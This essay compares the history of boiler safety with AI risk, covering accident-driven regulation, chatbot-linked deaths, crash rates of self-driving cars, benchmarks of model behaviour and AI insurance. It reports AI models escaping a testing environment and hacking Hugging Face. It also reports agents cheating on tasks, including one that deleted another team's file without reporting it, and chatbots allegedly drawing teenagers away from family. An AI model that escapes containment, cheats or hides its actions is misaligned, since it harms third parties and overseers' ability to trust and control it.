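4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

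The conclusion is that we should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. An optimist might reject the first premise by arguing that safety methods could improve faster than the danger grows. The three reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that causing harm is much easier than achieving near-perfect safety.

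A more serious problem is that the argument leaves out the deaths a safeguard prevents after the first failure. Suppose an AI system fails every ten years without a safeguard and every twenty years with it. A failure in year 10 would kill 20,000 people, and the toll of a failure doubles every ten years after that. By delaying the first failure to year 20, the safeguard raises its toll from 20,000 to 40,000. But over forty years, the failures kill 300,000 people without the safeguard and 200,000 with it.

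Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer people who look beyond the first failure by saying that the same reasoning applies to each later one. In this example, each failure is worse with the safeguard, but there are only half as many. They accept a similar point about a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be bigger.

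The argument becomes much stronger if an early failure changes what people do. If 20,000 deaths in year 10 led governments to stop building such systems, a safeguard that postponed the failure would have led to more deaths. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this case in *AI Survival Stories*. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that people worried about AI should prepare to use accidents, or near-accidents, to win a ban on dangerous research.

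In their view, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Most British boiler explosions killed only one or two people, and each seemed to have a simple remedy, such as replacing a rusty plate or dismissing a careless attendant. This may help explain why 483 explosions in the 1860s did not lead to a law. It also suggests that a long series of small AI accidents could lead to little reform.

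The Manchester association is better evidence for the philosophers' argument, since it prevented some explosions and probably delayed compulsory inspection. But that doesn't mean it should have let its members' boilers explode. Hundreds of other explosions had failed to persuade Parliament to act, so a few more might only have killed more people.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might be impossible to recover from. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they were too powerful to control, giving no warning. And people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility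 when they then called for a ban.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any sense that matters morally. They want people to be ready to turn an accident into policy when one happens. This position is much easier to defend and is compatible with trying hard to prevent accidents. But in their original paper, they also wrote that people who take the strategy seriously may have reason to prefer rules that hold companies responsible after an accident over rules that require a licence before release, partly because licences prevent more accidents.

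A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, makes a simpler objection to the climbing argument. The main safety measure that many people in the field want is a pause. The comparison premise does not apply to a pause, because a pause would not help AI become more powerful before it fails, and the climber could also come down instead of falling.

### Can a failed test replace a disaster?

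If people could learn as much from a failed test as from a disaster, nobody would have to die first. The Franklin Institute's test explosions in a quarry showed that engineers can learn this way, though they did less to create political will. Congress had the results in 1836, but the law it passed two years later did not even require inspectors to test boilers.

In a recent example from the AI industry, OpenAI's models broke out of a secure testing environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice at the time. It then slowed some of its high-risk training and testing while it rebuilt its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. In August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue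 AI attack on Hugging Face*). Still, the failure was unplanned and harmed another company, and OpenAI decided for itself how much to slow down.

Governments can also act on AI before anyone dies. In 2023, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, one of the cases in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). The authority could act quickly because it already had legal powers, but new powers take longer. In June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face incident, Representative Josh Gottheimer said he was preparing a bill to require testing of the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. A bill can fail without being debated, as the British boiler bills of 1869 to 1872 show.

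Safety measures may depend more on who controls a technology than on whether anyone has died. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Deepfakes were not restrained in a comparable way, because anonymous users make them and no single company can stop them all. The paper's statistical evidence is weak, since none of the 17 events it examined for self-driving cars had a significant effect on reported incidents. But the explanation fits boilers, which belonged to thousands of separate owners. A few companies control the most advanced AI models, so those companies should be easier to hold to account than boiler owners were, except where anyone can download a model and run it.

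An organization can carry on as before even after a clear warning. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how people come to treat a warning sign as normal when nothing terrible follows it. On space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The owners at Aberaman had reasoned in much the same way about their pitted boiler plates.

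Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies could make the same mistake, because a model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how often organizations learn from near misses. Even deaths don't guarantee that anyone will learn in time. The same flight-control software contributed to two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners less than five months apart.

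A failed test is easier to ignore than a disaster if the people who ran the test can decide afterwards what the result means. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing, and that independent investigators publish their findings. A government can also set the consequences of failure before the test is run. Under the steamboat law of 1852, a boiler had to pass a water test every year before its owner could get a certificate to carry passengers. An inspector could therefore refuse the certificate because a boiler had failed the test, even if it had never hurt anyone.

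## How often do AI systems cause deaths, and how much do harm rates differ?

Nobody knows how many people AI systems kill. Driverless taxis have covered enough miles to have a reliable injury rate, which is far lower than human drivers'. Some people have died after confiding in a chatbot, and their families have sued, but nobody knows how many users chatbots have harmed or saved. Current AI models behave very differently from one another in safety tests, which suggests that much of their bad behaviour is avoidable, though these tests don't measure deaths.

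### The Garcia and Raine cases

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that the service had drawn her son into an intense emotional relationship and responded badly when he mentioned suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death.

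The two sides told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide the question. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with a teenager's family. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after several families had sued it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

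Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, replying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use.

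Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. Both sides accept that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they disagree about whether he would have survived if he hadn't used it.

*Raine* does not seem to have reached a verdict. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many similar cases into one proceeding, and that in October 2026 more were still expected to join it. That month, plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that the company falsely told parents and other users its products were safe.

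The private lawsuits cover several kinds of harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, says that one case concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In another, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT's medical advice for her death.

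Causation may be easier to judge in the epilepsy case than in the others. A court can compare the advice with what a competent doctor would have said, and ask whether the patient followed it. After a suicide, the court has to work out what a person in despair would have done without the chatbot.

### Users in distress

The best figures on distressed users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

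Most of these people were probably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have felt better afterwards. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could be far off. But the estimates show how often ChatGPT has the chance to make things better or worse.

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By its own automated scoring, an updated GPT-5 failed to follow the company's guidelines in 9% of them, down from 23% for the previous version a few months earlier. OpenAI chose hard cases and wrote the guidelines itself, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users get a bad response. But the improvement shows that the older version's failure rate was avoidable in 2025.

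### Why chatbots have no death rate

A chatbot's overall effect on deaths could be written as

net death rate = (deaths caused − deaths prevented) ÷ exposure

Exposure is the easiest of the three to estimate, but even that estimate is rough. Altman has said ChatGPT has almost a billion users. One user may ask for a recipe once a week while another talks to the chatbot all night, so a rate per user does not show most of the difference in risk.

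People dispute which deaths to count. Dividing the 16 deaths on Coker's Wikipedia list by a billion users gives fewer than 2 per 100 million users, but that rate means very little because the list is probably incomplete and some of the deaths may have had other causes.

Such a list could miss a large effect on suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people die by suicide each year, about 9 in every 100,000. If chatbot users face the same risk as everyone else, about 90,000 of every billion users would die by suicide each year, and most of those deaths would have nothing to do with a chatbot. If chatbots raised or lowered that risk by 1%, they would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year. That is far more than the number of known deaths, and nobody has measured the risk precisely enough to rule out either effect.

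Prevented deaths are even harder to count, because someone who calls a friend or goes to hospital at a chatbot's suggestion has no reason to tell a journalist or a lawyer. Chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths and prevented others, but nobody knows which number is larger.

### What incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, relies mainly on news reports. Its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. Hartford Steam Boiler also compiled its list of American boiler explosions from newspapers, and it missed many explosions.

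The databases probably undercount deaths in which a chatbot played some part, because these deaths are easier to miss than a boiler explosion, which the neighbours would hear. A family may never unlock a dead relative's phone, or may find the conversations and not want to make them public. Journalists are also more likely to notice a death in a country and language they already cover. However, the databases may include some deaths that a chatbot did not cause.

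The total number of incidents is also a poor measure of deaths, because a database may count a fake video and a fatal crash as one incident each. If the total doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or reporters may be paying more attention. The databases are most useful for showing that a particular kind of failure has already happened. If it happens again, developers will find it harder to claim they didn't know it could happen.

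Road crashes have better records. Since 2021, the American road safety regulator has required companies to report serious crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use shortly beforehand. These records can still mislead, because a car that automatically sends data to its maker will produce more reports than one that doesn't, and the regulator does not publish the number of miles people drive with each driver-assistance system.

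### Do a few deaths matter?

About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, while the worldwide list of known chatbot deaths can be read in a few minutes. Coker's plea for proportion is reasonable as an argument about priorities, since a legislature that spends a month on chatbots has less time for road safety. Safeguards can also do harm. A chatbot that refused to discuss sadness might drive away many people who would have benefited from talking.

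But we can't tell from the small number of deaths whether anyone could have prevented them. Boiler explosions were also a rare cause of death in Britain in the 1860s, yet inspecting every boiler would probably have saved hundreds of people in that decade. The select committee of 1870 used the rarity of these deaths as a reason to reject compulsory inspection.

The rarer these deaths are, the less a safeguard against them should cost. A safeguard that added a dollar a year per user for a billion users would be very expensive if it prevented ten deaths. A warning that costs almost nothing and rarely annoys anyone could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a few deaths. The cost and effect of each safeguard matter more than how chatbot deaths compare with car crash deaths.

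### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes comparisons between its taxis and human drivers.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
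| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

These rates mean that Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

The human rates come from police records in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. The human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high on Waymo's routes in San Francisco as on those in Phoenix, so a comparison with the national average would have been misleading.

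Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this correction.

The comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers as well as people in old cars without modern safety features. That makes sense if we want to know whether the streets have become safer. But many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, and for them the benefit may be smaller. Waymo says no public data are good enough for a comparison with taxi drivers.

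The results also don't apply to every road. None of the cities gets much snow, and analysts warn that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The company analyses its own record, but it uses crashes it must report to the government and publishes the data so that others can check its work.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. With so few deaths expected, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Measuring the death rate precisely will take far more driving, though a 95% fall in serious crashes makes a large fall in deaths likely.

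So far, Waymo's cars have had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers. This is evidence against Koopman and Widen's suggestion that self-driving cars might protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Waymo's cars improved least on human drivers in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected.

In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars. That number is the expected number of crashes minus the actual number, counting one injured person per crash. It depends on the choice of comparison group, but nobody has a similar estimate of the harm chatbots prevent.

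### Cars that still need a driver

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer the car and control its speed, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas without Autopilot in use and one per 702,000 miles for American cars in general. By these figures, cars using Autopilot crash about one-ninth as often per mile as the average American car.

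Tesla did not compare crash rates on the same kinds of roads, however, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on highways and 1.8 times on city streets, whether or not Autopilot is on. If people use Autopilot only on highways and drive half their other miles on city streets, the rates will be 0.2 with Autopilot and 1.0 without it. Autopilot would look five times as safe even though it had prevented no crashes.

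Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to correct for this using earlier Tesla figures. Most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared once he allowed for the type of road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared the crash records of Nissan and BMW cars with and without such systems and found little evidence that the systems prevented crashes.

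No crash rate for driver assistance is therefore as trustworthy as Waymo's. The two technologies also need separate figures because they fail in different ways. Waymo's cars have to handle hazards without a driver, while the safety of a driver-assistance system depends on whether the driver is paying attention.

### Do AI models of the same date differ?

German and American boilers of the 1880s had very different death rates, which is strong evidence that the higher rate was not inherent in steam power. Comparing chatbots in the same way would require deaths per user for each product. No one has those figures, but independent tests measure how the models behave.

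The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

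That range exaggerates the difference between models from the same period, because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than Google's Gemini 4 models. Among models that Gray Swan reported on within a single week in November, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest of these rates was still about 23 times the lowest.

Small differences between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

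A second set of tests measures whether models decline to answer questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, asks them 6,000 difficult factual questions, penalizes wrong guesses, and calculates how often a model guessed when it could not give the correct answer. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

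A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the other. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests but the highest of these four guessing rates. The cheating rate matters more to a buyer who wants an agent to work unsupervised, while the guessing rate matters more to someone looking up facts about an illness.

A model can get a low guessing rate by declining to answer almost everything, so a low rate alone does not make it useful. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that answers 67% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives wrong answers to about 17% of all questions, but it also gives far more correct answers than a model that declines almost everything.

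Rates can also change quickly between versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, guessed on 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Guessing less often did not make the model less accurate.

These tests measure how models behave, not how many deaths they cause. A wrong guess about a medicine could kill someone, but guessing the wrong year for a battle is harmless. Nobody has shown that a model that cheats or guesses half as often causes half as many deaths. Still, when one company sells a model that rarely cheats, its competitors can't easily claim that frequent cheating is unavoidable in AI.

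### Safeguards that already existed

In some fatal cases, the people responsible already had a safeguard or could have copied one. The clearest example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it for whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions. Uber's safety driver was also not watching the road.

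Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking system because two computers controlling the same brakes could interfere with each other. But it put the car on public roads before it had an adequate replacement. When Uber resumed testing that December, it left Volvo's system on.

Investigators had identified the problem with Tesla's Autopilot before a second, very similar death. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing Joshua Brown. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers allow such systems only on the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. In March 2019 another Tesla using Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Florida, killing Jeremy Banner.

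By then, General Motors was selling Super Cruise, which tracked the driver's eyes and worked only on mapped freeways. Neither Florida crash happened on such a road, so a similar limit would have kept Autopilot from operating there. Tesla started using a camera to monitor drivers in 2021. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars to add more warnings. Some crashes still happened, and the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the changes were enough.

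The case against chatbot makers is less certain, because it is hard to know whether a particular safeguard would have prevented a suicide. But some measures were available. Since 2010, Google had been showing a helpline number to people who searched for suicide. Character.AI announced in October 2024, almost eight months after Sewell Setzer's death, that it had recently added a similar message. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

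Garcia's lawsuit was national news six months before Adam Raine died, so OpenAI had reason to know that a teenager might confide in a chatbot about suicide. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards in 2024 by instructing the model to continue such conversations instead of refusing them. That change could have had a good purpose, since a refusal may leave a distressed person feeling more alone. But on the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where people are most likely to become attached to a chatbot.

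In September 2025, five months after Adam's death, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of serious distress. Parents have to set up the controls with their child, so they don't help a teenager who uses the chatbot in secret.

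## Can insurers reduce harm from AI as boiler insurers did?

OpenAI and Character.AI added some of their safeguards for teenagers only after teenagers had died. An insurer that expected to pay claims over such deaths might have asked for those safeguards earlier, much as boiler insurers asked owners for repairs.

Insurers have a good chance of reducing harm from self-driving cars and from AI agents that do office work. Their chances are worse with chatbots that talk to vulnerable people, and they will probably not insure catastrophic risks unless the law makes someone cover them. So far, many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies.

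### What made boilers worth inspecting

Boiler explosions were suited to insurance because they were common enough to price, they happened separately, each loss was limited, engineers could usually find the cause, and inspection cost less than the damage it prevented.

At the British rate of about 2 explosions a year for every 10,000 inspected boilers, even a large insurer saw only a few explosions each year, but its inspectors found far more defects. Fitch reproduces a table showing that inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous. An insurer could therefore learn which boilers were wearing out before they exploded.

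Nothing would make boilers in different towns explode at the same time, either. Thirty-six blew up at once at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but that was a local disaster. Thousands of boilers shared the same weak type of seam, but the cracks opened in different years, so insurers could pay for one explosion at a time.

Insurers also limited their losses by limiting cover. Until a few years before Fitch wrote in about 1916, they considered $5,000 of cover per boiler a proper average. The Grover factory explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property, so a boiler owner with an ordinary policy could still lose a great deal.

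Fitch's formula for a fair premium shows how much of the money went on prevention:

yearly premium in dollars = 25*N* + *L* + 2*M* + 0.1*NM*

Here *N* is the number of boilers, *M* is the cover in thousands of dollars, and *L* adjusts for how far inspectors have to travel. The first two terms are for inspection and overheads, and the last two are for losses. An owner with two boilers and $10,000 of cover would pay $50 plus the travel adjustment for inspection and overheads, but only $22 for losses.

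Inspection saves an insurer money when

fall in the chance of an explosion × cost of an explosion to the insurer > cost of inspection

Suppose that inspecting a boiler costs $25 a year and cuts its chance of exploding from 20 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The inspection pays for itself only if an explosion would cost the insurer more than $25,000. Insurers therefore had little reason of their own to inspect under a small policy, as in Britain, but a strong one under a policy for several hundred thousand dollars, which was no longer unusual by 1916.

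### Four kinds of AI loss

Self-driving cars meet most of these conditions. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to find crashes fairly easy to model, because crashes are visible and happen often enough to produce good data. Other AI losses differ so much from one another that whether insurers can reduce them needs a separate answer for each kind.

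| | Injury linked to a chatbot | Mistake by a business's AI agent | Fault in a model that thousands of firms use | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough losses to price? | Few known claims | Probably, but firms rarely report them | Few so far | None |
| Separate losses? | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Limited size? | Usually | Usually | Small for each firm, huge in total | No |
| Traceable cause? | Often disputed | Usually, if the firm keeps logs | Usually | Uncertain |
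| Cheap to prevent? | Some safeguards are | Often | For the developer, but not for its customers | Unknown |

A business's AI agent that makes mistakes is the closest match to a boiler. It might order the wrong supplies, send money to the wrong account or quote a customer the wrong price. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. An insurer can price many small losses like that one and ask for cheap precautions, such as a limit on what the agent may spend without a person's approval.

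Chatbot injuries are harder to price because the two sides often disagree about whether the chatbot caused the harm, as they do in the Raine case. Injuries to different users can also share a cause, because when a developer changes how its chatbot responds to people in despair, the change reaches every user at once.

A fault in a widely used model is a much bigger problem for an insurer than separate, unrelated faults because it can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of a loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect two claims a year, and the chance of more than ten is below 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that all the businesses use the same model, and that they all have a loss if it fails and none otherwise. The average is still two claims a year, but the insurer receives none in almost every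 year and 10,000 in a bad one. It would have to keep enough money to pay 10,000 claims while collecting only enough in premiums to cover two a year.

Ordinary software has already failed in a similar way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars. A developer can repair a shared fault once for everybody, which is an advantage over boilers. But an insurer that covers only the developer's customers has no contract with the developer, the only company that can make the repair.

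### Policies that leave AI out

The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. Its optional forms, dated January 2026, let insurers exclude generative AI from businesses' liability policies. One form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes product liability cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower form removes only cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The broadest form removes cover for all three kinds of harm from a general liability policy, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", an association of insurance agents.

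The forms define generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to draft the instructions for a cleaning product, an employee edits them, and a customer follows them and gets burned. The shop and its insurer could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI.

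Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. In July 2026 it was too early to say, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), though one person interviewed expected "rapid adoption". In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

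An exclusion could make a business more careful because the business then bears the whole loss, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Some firms may also be covered by other policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business. The law firm's advice is about recovering money, though, and an insurer whose policy covers AI by accident has had no reason to inspect the AI.

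### Policies that cover AI

A few companies sell insurance for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of some AI systems since 2018. It also owns Hartford Steam Boiler, which still employs more than 1,200 engineers, inspectors and technicians, about half its staff.

In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from Armilla, a Canadian start-up. Armilla tests a model first, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the test. For example, a client might have a claim if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Like boiler insurance, the policy covers deterioration, but it would not pay out for a model that was consistently bad from the start.

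The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company has to pass an independent audit and technical tests, and the tests continue through the year. AIUC's founders and a colleague compare their plan to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin helped to start in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*).

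Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans something even closer to boiler inspection. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions, and insure the remaining risk. Harbor could lose its own money if its monitoring failed, which was the reason for combining boiler inspection with insurance.

Insurers have a commercial reason to enter this market, since *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) warns that they may lose car insurance business while demand grows for cover on AI agents. But none of these companies seems to have published figures showing that its clients suffer fewer losses than other firms. Any such figures could reflect the same selection effect as the British boiler figures.

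### What can an inspector examine?

An inspector can give an AI agent hostile instructions to see whether it misbehaves, a method called red-teaming. The inspector can also read the agent's logs and check which accounts it can reach. But if a client rents its model from a developer, the insurer usually can't examine the model's internals or how the developer trained it. The developer may also replace the model a week after the inspection, whereas boilers corroded slowly enough that a yearly internal examination was useful.

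Independent tests could help insurers set prices. An insurer could charge less to firms whose AI models cheated less often in Gray Swan's tests, as British insurers charged less for newer boilers. But the insurer would first need evidence that those models lead to fewer or smaller claims.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will get such evidence soon, because insurers struggled to get it for cyberattacks. The law did not require companies to report most attacks, so insurers didn't know how common they were. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) rose unexpectedly, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums in response. Insurers judged their clients' defences by questionnaires that missed important details, and based most premiums on a client's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore saved little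 on its insurance.

Trout, who works for AIUC, replies that every new risk lacks a loss history and that AI systems are cheap to test. He adds that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Even a crude premium that rises with the amount of AI a company uses would discourage some excessive risk-taking.

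The history of boilers supports Trout on the missing data. According to Fitch, Hartford Steam Boiler's founders had little British experience to go on and probably set their first premiums largely by judgment. But their inspectors already knew that a cracked plate or a jammed valve was dangerous. AI inspectors often lack such knowledge, and they can't simply borrow it from computer security. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber protections did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that insurers need new checklists.

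### Do insurers prevent harm or encourage it?

Fairbairn feared that insurance would make boiler owners careless. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurance can make people more careful instead. An insurer learns from thousands of clients which precautions work, and it can attract more clients by requiring the cheap ones and lowering its premiums. Once a client has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents. It can also make the client pay the first part of any loss, so the client still has a reason to take care.

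Two other legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, call this view the "regulation thesis" and are much more doubtful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the evidence on both sides. Critics point to insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or that helped clients avoid lawsuits without making anything safer. They also argue that most of an insurer's efforts merely offset the carelessness that its own policies create. Trout's model of the problem amounts to

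net reduction in harm = harm the insurer prevents − extra harm from moral hazard

Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from underground fuel tanks. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a study of a change in the law that made tank owners switch from a government fund to private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and accidents fell by more than 20%. In Michigan alone, this prevented an estimated 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved $400 million in cleanup costs. The study shows that insurance with risk-based prices worked better than a government fund, but not that insured owners were more careful than owners with no cover would have been, which is the comparison critics care about.

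Ben-Shahar and Logue could have discussed boilers more. Their condensed article, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* (Cato Institute), takes its examples from products, workplaces, cars and homes. Logue's *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (2015) does say that insurers first developed inspection for boilers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue mainly from cyber insurance, which is closer to AI but also one of the harder cases for insurers.

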